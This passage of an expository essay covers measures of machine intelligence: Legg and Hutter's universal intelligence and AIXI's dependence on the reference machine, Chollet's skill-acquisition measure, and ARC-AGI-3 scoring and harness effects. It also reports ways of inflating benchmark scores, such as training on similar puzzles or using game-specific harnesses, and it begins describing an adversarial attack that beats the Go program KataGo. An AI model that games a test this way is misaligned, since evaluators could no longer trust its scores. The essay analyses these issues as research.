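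AIXI has the highest weighted average reward across environments, which is what Υ measures. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, that AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment.

Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for some environment, a person would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Hutter defend their uncomputable definition by comparing it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern at all. No finite set of checks can confirm that a sequence is random, but if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed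 them all. This is a good reason to separate a definition from the tests that approximate it, as long as there is one definite quantity to approximate.

### Two agents, two programming languages

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, choosing a language means choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In the same three environments, the specialist agent gets all the reward in the first and none in the others, while the generalist agent does moderately well in the first and well in the other two.

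| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Length and weight in language A | Length and weight in language B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.4 | 1 bit, 1/2 | 4 bits, 1/16 |
| Second | 0 | 0.8 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 2 bits, 1/4 |
| Third | 0 | 0.8 | 4 bits, 1/16 | 1 bit, 1/2 |

In language A, the specialist scores 1/2 × 1 = 0.50 and the generalist scores 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.45, so the specialist wins. In language B, with the same agents and environments, the specialist scores 0.0625 and the generalist scores 0.025 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.625.

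Real programming languages differ in similar ways. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a reference machine resembling Lisp would give more weight to environments that can be described compactly as lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour environments built from logical rules.

Mathematicians usually dismiss such differences by citing the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose language can run programs from any other using a translator of some fixed length, say *c* bits. Changing the language therefore changes an object's complexity by at most a constant. A difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a string whose shortest program is a million bits long.

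In Υ, however, the length is an exponent, so a change of *c* bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 2^*c*. No length in the example changes by more than 3 bits, so no weight changes by more than a factor of 8, yet the order still reverses. A translator of 100 bits would allow a factor of about 10^30. The theorem implies only that the two sets of weights stay within a fixed factor of each other, which is far too loose a bound to preserve a ranking.

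### How far the dependence goes

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the relative intelligence of two agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect has no limit in the worst case.

They begin with pure prediction, where the invariance theorem does give useful protection. A program that predicts a sequence sees every item whatever it guesses, so bad starting weights cause only a limited number of extra mistakes. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its starting weights make an action look disastrous, it may never try the action and so never discover the error.

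Leike and Hutter's main construction works for any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. For that policy, they describe an environment that looks ordinary as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever after any other action. They then choose a reference machine on which this "hell" has a very short program, which gives it a high starting probability. Suppose that probability is 99%. Doing anything else then has an expected reward of at most 0.01, so AIXI does nothing as long as it expects more reward than that from doing nothing. It can't discover its mistake, because the evidence it gets while doing nothing fits hell and the ordinary world equally well. They call these starting weights a dogmatic prior. In a task of guessing bits, such a prior could keep AIXI on a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

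AIXI built with one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with another. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitably chosen machine. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective" and AIXI a "relative theory".

Leike and Hutter prove that, in the full set of computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. If two agents would ever act differently, there is an environment that gives the first full reward from that moment on and the second none, and another that does the reverse. Some admissible choice of weights therefore puts either agent ahead, so their ranking depends on the weights.

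### What defenders reply

These machines seem contrived. A language is not a neutral standard if its shortest programs describe a world where everything except idleness is punished. Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but they point out that no one has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In the most serious attempt to define one, Markus Müller looked at how easily universal machines simulate one another and hoped that the process would settle on a stable set of preferred machines, but he found that no such set exists.

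Another proposal is to accept only machines that need short translators to and from a standard machine. This rule can still admit a rigged machine. With the dogmatic prior set at about 99%, the rigged machine needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. A translator in the other direction has to include a description of the favoured policy, but that is very short if the policy is to do nothing. Someone would also have to choose the standard machine, which brings back the original problem. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard, who had raised the reference-machine objection in 2009, discussed the simpler rule of using the universal machine with the fewest internal states. This would produce a definite score, but it would not show that success in the environments with short programs on that machine is the best evidence of intelligence.

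Another option is to change the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration to AIXI, for example by Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes it less likely to remain trapped by its starting weights. But it doesn't fix the measure, because an examiner must still choose weights to calculate a score. Exploration can also be dangerous. Leike and Hutter note that one agent is guaranteed to succeed eventually because it takes actions that it rates as very likely to be dangerous.

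Genewein and colleagues give the most modest defence of the score, describing their own use of it as "not literal". They use it to show what happens as a test covers larger and larger classes of tasks. They suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could give more weight to tasks of human interest. They also concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice as well as in theory.

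This defence seems right when one system does much better than another on nearly every task that anyone would include, because it will score higher under every sensible set of weights. For example, an agent that earned 0.8 in all three environments above would beat one that earned 0.4 in all three, in either language. But when two systems have different strengths, as the specialist and the generalist do, their order depends on the weights. Those weights then come from human interests, although Legg and Hutter had hoped to base the measure on computation alone.

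### Attempts at a usable test

An earlier, related test, the C-test of José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado (1998), asks people to continue letter sequences of known complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has complexity 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has complexity 12, because it interleaves two simpler sequences. The test's measure of complexity includes a penalty for running time, which avoids the problem of programs that never stop. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave reasonable results with people, but they object that the test-taker only watches, whereas "succeeding in the real world requires you to be more than an insightful spectator".

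Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive successor, the anytime test, in 2010. The examiner can stop it at any moment and still have a score, which should become more accurate the longer the test runs. The test starts with very simple environments and short time limits, moves to harder ones after success and returns to easier ones after failure, so in principle it can suit an insect, a child or a fast computer program. The environments must be balanced so that random actions earn zero on average, and the agent must always still be able to affect its rewards. The second condition would exclude the inescapable hells that Leike and Hutter later used. An examiner could still favour one kind of agent through the choice of environments.

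A related group tried a much simpler version of the test on people. The test-taker moved among three, six or nine states while reward and punishment moved along a fixed random path. Legg and Veness report that people did no better than Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought in each situation. Few would conclude that the algorithm is as intelligent as a person. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments contained mainly random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. This illustrates how much a "universal" test depends on the environments sampled.

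Legg and Veness built their own approximation, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ, directly from the formula. They generate programs at random, bit by bit, in BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Each extra bit halves the chance of producing a particular program, so short programs turn up more often and there is no need to calculate weights. Each program serves as an environment, and an agent's AIQ is its average reward across the sample. They discard programs that take more than 1,000 steps in a turn, treating them as if they would never stop. They also reverse the rewards in each environment with a probability of one half, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

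They compared six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. In episodes of 100,000 turns, the agents finished in the expected order. From lowest to highest, they were a random agent, an agent that only tracked the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI. MC-AIXI is a practical approximation to AIXI that learns a limited model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures. In shorter episodes it lost its lead because it learned more slowly. So a ranking by goal achievement depends on how much experience each agent gets, much as Marta's and Joe's places in the sailing example depended on hours and turns.

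The AIQ results are encouraging evidence that the choice of reference machine affects rankings less than feared. The ranking hardly changed when Legg and Veness altered details of their machine, such as the number of symbols on its tape. But they tested only small variations of a single language, which they call one data point, and the agents were mostly successive improvements of the same basic design. Different weights are most likely to produce the same ranking for agents like these. A harder test would use several unrelated languages to rank agents with very different strengths.

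*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a separate objection, that environments of complexity 100 or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Some limited set of environments must settle nearly all of any score, because the weights have a finite total. The cut-off is less clear, because each long program weighs little but there are a great many of them. The test is biased towards simplicity, but this doesn't reduce it to trivial puzzles. In Legg and Veness's BF sample, just over 60% of the environments had programs of more than ten symbols, and by 30 symbols many were incomprehensible to Legg and Veness when they inspected them.

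### Optimisation and the cost of success

In a blog post of 28 October 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a similar definition of intelligence that also accounts for efficiency, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. Optimisation here means steering events towards outcomes that rank high in the agent's preferences. One can measure it by the fraction of possible outcomes that would have been at least as good as the one the agent achieved. If that fraction is one in 1,024, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power, since 2^10 is 1,024. "Cross-domain" excludes systems that can do this in only one field. "Efficient" means dividing the optimisation power by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into making the system.

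Natural selection shows why Yudkowsky wanted to divide results by the resources used. It has produced eyes and wings, which are extremely improbable arrangements of matter, but it took millions of years and vast numbers of deaths. It would rank as brilliant if judged only by its results, but it looks stupid by human standards once those results are divided by the time and lives they took.

Legg and Hutter reject resource limits as part of the definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat learned and solved problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent because its brain is smaller. They treat efficiency, meaning intelligence per unit of computation, as a separate and important quantity. Their argument also applies to Wang's definition, which requires a system to work with too little knowledge and time. They consider this requirement unnecessary if every real system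 faces those limits, and wrong if some future machine doesn't.

The rat is a strong counterexample to dividing by brain size. Dividing a machine's score by its computing time also gives awkward results. If one program scores 0.6 using 1,000 units of computing time and a tiny one scores 0.01 using one unit, the tiny program comes out far ahead, though it can do almost nothing. Yudkowsky's other denominator, earlier optimisation, is harder to dismiss, because it bears on who deserves credit for a success. Much of Deep Blue's skill at chess came from engineers who spent years on it. But there is no agreed way to measure their effort, or the optimisation evolution did in producing the human brain. It is more practical to report the score and the resources separately, or to compare systems given the same resources.

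### What the score leaves out

The score partly measures learning. Many environments look the same at first but reward different actions, so an agent that ignores its results will do badly in some of them. Agents that learn quickly collect more reward before it runs out, and Legg and Hutter consider it a strength of their definition that this "data efficient" behaviour raises the score. Experience is measured in turns of interaction.

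Yet a high score doesn't show whether an agent learned its skills or started with them. Leike and Hutter point out that a table could list AIXI's actions for every possible history of the first *k* turns. If *k* were large enough, later rewards would be negligible and the table would score almost as well as AIXI. This is Block's lookup machine with rewards instead of conversation. The table's actions would change in response to results, as a learner's do, but someone would have had to enter them all beforehand. Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" how an agent works if it succeeds in a huge range of environments. That is consistent with measuring goal achievement rather than learning.

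The same ambiguity affects comparisons with language models. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a model's design and training method, scored over the model's whole lifetime. A finished model should be compared with an AIXI that has already received the same training text. The two comparisons could easily rank the same models differently. François Chollet later addressed this directly with a measure of intelligence based on how efficiently a system acquires skill from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge.

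The score also depends on what the agent wants. Leike and Hutter observe that the lowest possible score is as hard to get as the highest, because an agent would need all of AIXI's abilities to collect as little reward as possible. An extremely capable agent that tries to minimize reward can therefore score very low, and a capable agent that is indifferent to reward can get a middling score. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to agents with other preferences over what happens. An examiner comparing two such agents would still have to decide whose goals to score them by.

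Legg and Hutter answer Searle much as they answer Block. They argue that understanding is relevant to their purpose only if it measurably affects performance, in which case Υ already includes it. But Υ is a single total, so it doesn't show how much understanding contributed. In language A, a specialist that earned 0.9 in the first environment would tie with the generalist at 0.45, and that score alone wouldn't show whether the agent had grasped one thing thoroughly or several things fairly well.

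## Chollet's measure of learning speed and the ARC tests

A large enough table of prepared actions would score almost as well as AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure, even though whoever filled in the table would have done all the thinking. Such a table has no intelligence under François Chollet's definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill, so a test of skill alone reveals little about the system being tested.

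A program can get its skill from built-in knowledge or from training data. In the first case, an engineer could study one type of IQ question and write a program to solve it. The program would pass, but only the engineer would have shown any intelligence. For the second case, Chollet describes a simple program that stores every situation it has met along with a good response, and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar one in its memory. With unlimited practice it could master any video game, but it would get no better at handling situations unlike the ones it had stored.

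Chollet's main real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below championship level took only days to find reliable ways to beat it. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with an unfamiliar character on the first try.

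Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". The more skill a system gains at tasks it wasn't prepared for, and the less built-in knowledge and practice it needs to do so, the more intelligent it is.

### The formula and three learners

Chollet separates a learner from what it produces. The learner practises a task and turns out a "skill program", a frozen method for doing that task, which an examiner then tries on new situations. Skill belongs to the frozen method and intelligence to the learner. In slightly simplified notation, the learner's intelligence is

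I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)].

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the examiner places on reaching it. C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula that get the learner to θ, so a learner that reaches θ only half the time loses half the credit.

Chollet measures the other three quantities against the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

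- P, the learner's priors, is the share of that program that the learner's initial state already supplies.
- E, its experience, is the relevant and new information it receives during practice, as a share of the program's length. Repetition adds nothing once the learner has absorbed a point, but it keeps adding to E until then, which penalises slow learners.
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the program that someone would still have to work out if they had both the learner's initial state and the simplest program that handles every practice case perfectly.

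A small example illustrates GD. A learner has to label points on a line as true or false, and during practice it sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero". If the test then asks about −0.1 and the right answer is true, this rule fails, but a longer program that remembers both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes extra program length, so the simplest rule that fits the past may generalise badly. The example shows only that this can happen, since the short rule would have succeeded if the right answer for −0.1 had been false.

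Suppose three programs learn a tile game whose shortest good strategy is 1,000 bits long. All three always reach the same standard, and both ω and θ are 1. The fast learner starts with 200 relevant bits, gets 400 more from 20 rounds of practice and works out the remaining 400. The slow learner starts with the same bits and practises on the same rounds, but learns nothing from them until it has gone through them three times. The prepared learner's developers built in 900 bits, so it needs only three rounds. It gets 50 bits from those rounds and works out the last 50.

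| Learner | Rounds of practice | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Slow | 60 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Prepared | 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The prepared program scores lowest on the formula, even though it needed the fewest rounds, because it started with most of the answer and had little left to generalise. A lookup table that held the whole strategy would score zero.

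Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, since they depend on shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's weights do. But the choice of programming language matters less here, because changing a program's length by ten bits barely alters a ratio like 400/1,000, while it can multiply one of Legg and Hutter's weights by 1,024. Chollet also doesn't try to find neutral weights for the tasks. He calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective" and recommends using tasks that matter to people.

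Chollet doesn't present this as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of his proposal in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. One reason is that once the fast learner has mastered the tile game, it would score zero on a new test of the same game, because it would have nothing left to learn. That is acceptable in a measure of learning speed, but most people would still want to give a mind some credit for what it already understands.

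### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet created the grid puzzles described earlier, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test for efficient learning without calculating the formula. Each puzzle gives about three examples. In one puzzle, a diagonal line grows across the grid and bounces off a red obstacle. The solver must build the output for a new grid from scratch, including its height and width. Every cell must be correct, and the original rules allow three attempts.

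ARC is designed to hold priors and experience roughly constant, so that differences in score come from the solver. Everyone gets the same few examples. All 1,000 original puzzles are different, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. The puzzles avoid language and rely only on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a set of assumptions that people may be born with. These include basic geometry and the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes, that some things pursue goals, and that small collections can be counted.

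Chollet listed several weaknesses in the test. He had not measured how much generalisation each puzzle demands or shown that a high score predicts success at anything else, and he wasn't sure that the puzzles captured innate knowledge correctly. Marking each puzzle right or wrong also didn't show how quickly a solver had learned. He suggested that a better test would let solvers ask for more cases and get feedback until they were reliable, then score them by how much feedback they needed.

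AI systems did poorly on the puzzles for about five years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching blindly through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, systems that kept training during the test reached 53.5%. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, then did much better.

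In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. People need about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 for a puzzle from the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). However, a solver can produce a correct grid without finding the intended rule.

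ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games and comes closer to the test Chollet had suggested. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then carry out a plan. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The games are turn-based, so fast reflexes don't help.

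### How ARC Prize scores a game

ARC Prize counts the actions a player takes on first meeting a game, including those spent exploring. It doesn't count thinking. For each level, the score is

S = (h / a)²,

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the human baseline. To set the baseline, ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game, ranked those who completed a given level by how many actions they used, and took the one in the middle, or the slower of the middle two.

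Suppose the baseline for the third level of a game is 20 actions and an AI needs 50. It scores (20/50)² = 16%. Without squaring, it would score 40%, which ARC Prize considers too high for such inefficient play. ARC Prize also stops an attempt at a level once the AI has used five times the baseline number of actions, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total, the second for 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. If this AI scored 100% on the first level, 64% on the second and 16% on the third, then got stuck, its score for the game would be (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.16) / 15, or 18.4%. An AI can earn extra credit for beating the baseline on a level. The paper's text limits a level's score to 115%, though its printed formula would allow about 132%. Either way, extra credit can't raise the score for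 a game above the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 6/15, or 40%. The final result is the average over all the games.

When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level. The baseline leaves out anyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records of play that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the average must be well below 100% if many people don't finish. A score of 100% therefore means completing every game at the pace of a typical successful player, which is better than most people manage.

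### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

At the March release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, or about seven per game. In a seven-level game, a model that matched the human baseline on the easy first level and completed no others would score 1/28, or 3.6%, so these models made very little progress.

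On 24 July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. ARC Prize had time to test it at only one level of reasoning effort. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare all companies' models. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory. These scores come from 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but shows to models running on companies' servers.

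No later official result seems to have replaced these. On 28 October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave the same two figures. The software vendor Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, but that is its own result with its own harness and isn't comparable with the 30.16%.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. Even the Standard results are not perfectly comparable over time. According to a reposted thread, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reworded its instructions around June to invite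 models to leave themselves notes, and didn't retest the six models it had already scored.

### What the harness changes

A language model normally reasons in private text before it acts. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness deleted this reasoning after every move, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model kept its reasoning, and a summary replaced old material that no longer fitted, a process called compaction. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

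OpenAI ran this test on its own model, using games that ARC Prize doesn't accept as evidence of progress. But ARC Prize later tested Astra on the semi-private games with different amounts of reasoning per move and found a similar effect, which it reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
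| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning made almost no difference with the adapter but usually helped a lot with the Standard harness. The most likely explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work the game out again at each turn, so it benefits from reasoning longer. It isn't clear why Astra, with the Standard harness, did worse with a little reasoning than with none.

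ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal test that is the same for every company. All the information needed to win is available, and the model decides what to write down. The foundation expects a future AGI to cope with those conditions. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, researchers who criticise the adapter score object that the adapter is proprietary and that rival developers can't use it.

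That is a good objection to comparing Astra's 99.9% with another company's score on the Standard harness, and 62.7% is the right figure for ranking models. But the adapter score seems more relevant to how fast a system learns. A learner has to retain what it has found out, and the people who set the baseline could remember their reasoning from one key press to the next. The Standard harness tests both learning and the ability to write good notes for a reader who remembers nothing else. The adapter contains no advice about the games, and OpenAI uses the same memory settings in its ordinary products.

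The adapter runs are also more direct evidence of learning speed than the 99.9%, which is too close to the maximum to reveal much. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Some of that gap may come from how people play. ARC Prize paid testers for attending and for each game they finished within a 90-minute session, so trying a key was often quicker for them than stopping to think. Even so, Astra clearly didn't need more experience of the games than people did.

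Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff expected AI systems to solve games but to need many more actions than people. They now describe a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game's rules plays it about as efficiently as a person. If that holds, counting actions as well as completed levels adds less information than the designers had hoped, at least for the best models.

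### Whether training counts as experience

In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation treats action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing. It counts actions from when a player first encounters a game, so the measure excludes what a model learned in training and what a person learned in childhood. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues similarly take Chollet's "skill acquisition" to mean working out a rule from a puzzle's examples, not long-term training.

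Chollet's formula accounts for training. If the learner is the training method, the training text is experience. If the learner is the finished model, whatever it learned from the text that bears on the task is part of its priors. Both quantities are in the denominator, so relevant knowledge lowers the score either way. The size of the training text matters much less than its relevance. Having read a million recipes barely lowers a model's score on a tile game, but having practised on a million similar tile games lowers it a lot.

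ARC Prize tries to make a model's relevant knowledge useless by inventing unfamiliar games without words, numbers or recognisable pictures. This is a sensible substitute for calculating how much of that knowledge the model has, which nobody can do, but it can't be complete, because general experience of games helps with almost any new one. For example, an experienced player expects a later level to combine earlier tricks. Models can learn this from text, and most people learn it by playing. Chollet advises comparing only systems with similar priors, and it is hard to say whether the priors of a person and a model trained on much of the internet are similar enough.

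On these games, then, Astra with the adapter learned faster per action than people did. No one can say whether it also learned faster per unit of all the relevant information it had ever received, because that total is unknown for both Astra and people.

The answer changes again if efficiency is measured in money. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems for solving the earlier ARC puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, and took this as support for Chollet's view. But the survey compared the cost of running the systems, and Chollet lists computing, time and energy as separate kinds of efficiency that an examiner could add to his measure. A system that learns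 from very few actions may need an enormous amount of computing.

### Buying a score on a learning test

Developers can also raise their score on a test of learning by practising for its format. The foundation believes that this happened with the first two ARC versions, intentionally or not. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, one kept private for the test will probably resemble one the model has seen. As evidence, the foundation cites a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as bare numbers. The model referred to the numbers by ARC's usual colours, such as green for 3, although the instructions didn't mention ARC or any colours. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from practice.

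Developers can also build skill at particular games into a harness. The foundation released one that scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying human moves. In a less extreme case, researchers at Duke University used a few of the public games to develop a harness for Claude Opus 4.6. It raised the model's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation therefore excludes public games from its official results and doesn't accept harnesses written specifically for ARC-AGI-3.

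The designers also deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. To check whether two games differ enough, they ask whether one program that solves both could be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar.

These precautions make it harder to raise a score by preparing specifically for the test, but they don't rule it out. ARC Prize can choose the harness, but it can't inspect a company's training data, and since March any developer has been able to study the public games and generate others in the same style. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% could reflect better general learning, practice on similar games, or both, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Practice alone is a less convincing explanation for Astra's score than it was for scores on the grid puzzles, because the private games differ from one another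 much more than the puzzles did.

### Why a full score doesn't prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, although executives at OpenAI and elsewhere suggested that it is. The foundation's reason is that the games are narrow. Unlike running a business or raising a child, they have rules that never change, actions that always have the same effect in the same situation, and levels with a definite end.

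By this definition, a system that fails to learn something ordinary people pick up in ten minutes is not AGI, as long as the test lets it use the abilities it has. Passing shows only that the system has acquired some skills efficiently, which is far from all of them. ARC Prize had warned at the launch that a full score would not prove a system was AGI, so it did not change its standard after Astra succeeded.

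ARC's history supports this caution. In 2019 Chollet suggested that a program with human-level ability on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called the idea highly speculative. By early 2026 leading models had nearly mastered the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but scored less than 1% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Some of that failure came from a harness that deleted their reasoning, but their success on the puzzles was still a poor predictor of their performance in the games. Chollet's 2019 paper also said that an ideal test should establish how well its scores predict success at a range of real-world tasks. Until someone does that for ARC-AGI-3, a score of 99.9% is evidence of fast learning in small, orderly games, and it is uncertain how much it shows about other kinds of learning.

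## Chess and Go programs, and whether human intelligence is general

Computers were beating people at small, orderly games long before ARC-AGI-3. In 1997, Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a chess match with two wins, one loss and three draws.

Deep Blue looked ahead assuming that each side would always play its best reply. Alpha-beta search let it skip much of this work. Suppose the computer has already found a move that leaves it a pawn ahead whatever Kasparov does. If it then finds that a second move would let him win a knight, it can reject that move without examining his other replies. Deep Blue judged the position at the end of each line by adding up features, such as the number of pieces and the safety of the king, that experts had chosen and weighted by hand. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*,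 note that programs of this kind can't take on other problems without a great deal of human work.

Deep Blue achieved one goal extremely well and learned almost nothing for itself. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety, says that Kasparov, who lost to Deep Blue at chess, would have won in almost any other domain and so counts as the more intelligent of the two. That follows if intelligence means achieving goals in many domains.

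### AlphaZero's hours and games

Twenty years later DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaZero, a program that starts with only the rules of chess and no expert knowledge. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In training, AlphaZero plays against itself. Before each move it explores 800 continuations, concentrating on those the network rates highly. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the moves favoured in the search, and its estimates move closer to the games' results. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from.

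Silver and colleagues used the same method for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

| Game | Program to beat | Time to overtake it | Total training time | Games of self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 9 hours | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours | 12 hours | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 34 hours | 21 million |

The fully trained chess version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in a 100-game match against Stockfish, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

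AlphaZero learned very quickly by the clock but very slowly by the number of games it played. In four hours it played about 19 million games, assuming it generated them at a steady rate, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. Its speed by the clock also depended on hardware. DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 specialised chips, and a single chip would have needed about five years for the 44 million games in the full training run.

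The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaZero, because people don't start from the rules alone. Coaches and books teach them what other players learned from a very large number of games, while AlphaZero rediscovered the common openings without this help. But even a well-read grandmaster has studied only a tiny fraction of 19 million games, so people probably do learn more from each game.

The general part of AlphaZero is its training method. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. In Chollet's terms, the method is the learner and each network is a skill program. People who disagree about whether AlphaZero is general or narrow may be talking about different parts of it.

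### How a weak player beat KataGo

Neither chess program shows whether such systems understand the games they win, but a study of Go offers better evidence. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. Connected stones of the same colour form a group, which the opponent captures by filling every empty point next to it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo learns from self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and is far stronger than any human professional. They trained a second program, the attacker, only on games against KataGo, which stayed fixed. The attacker could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to the network's parameters. It first played early, weak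 versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

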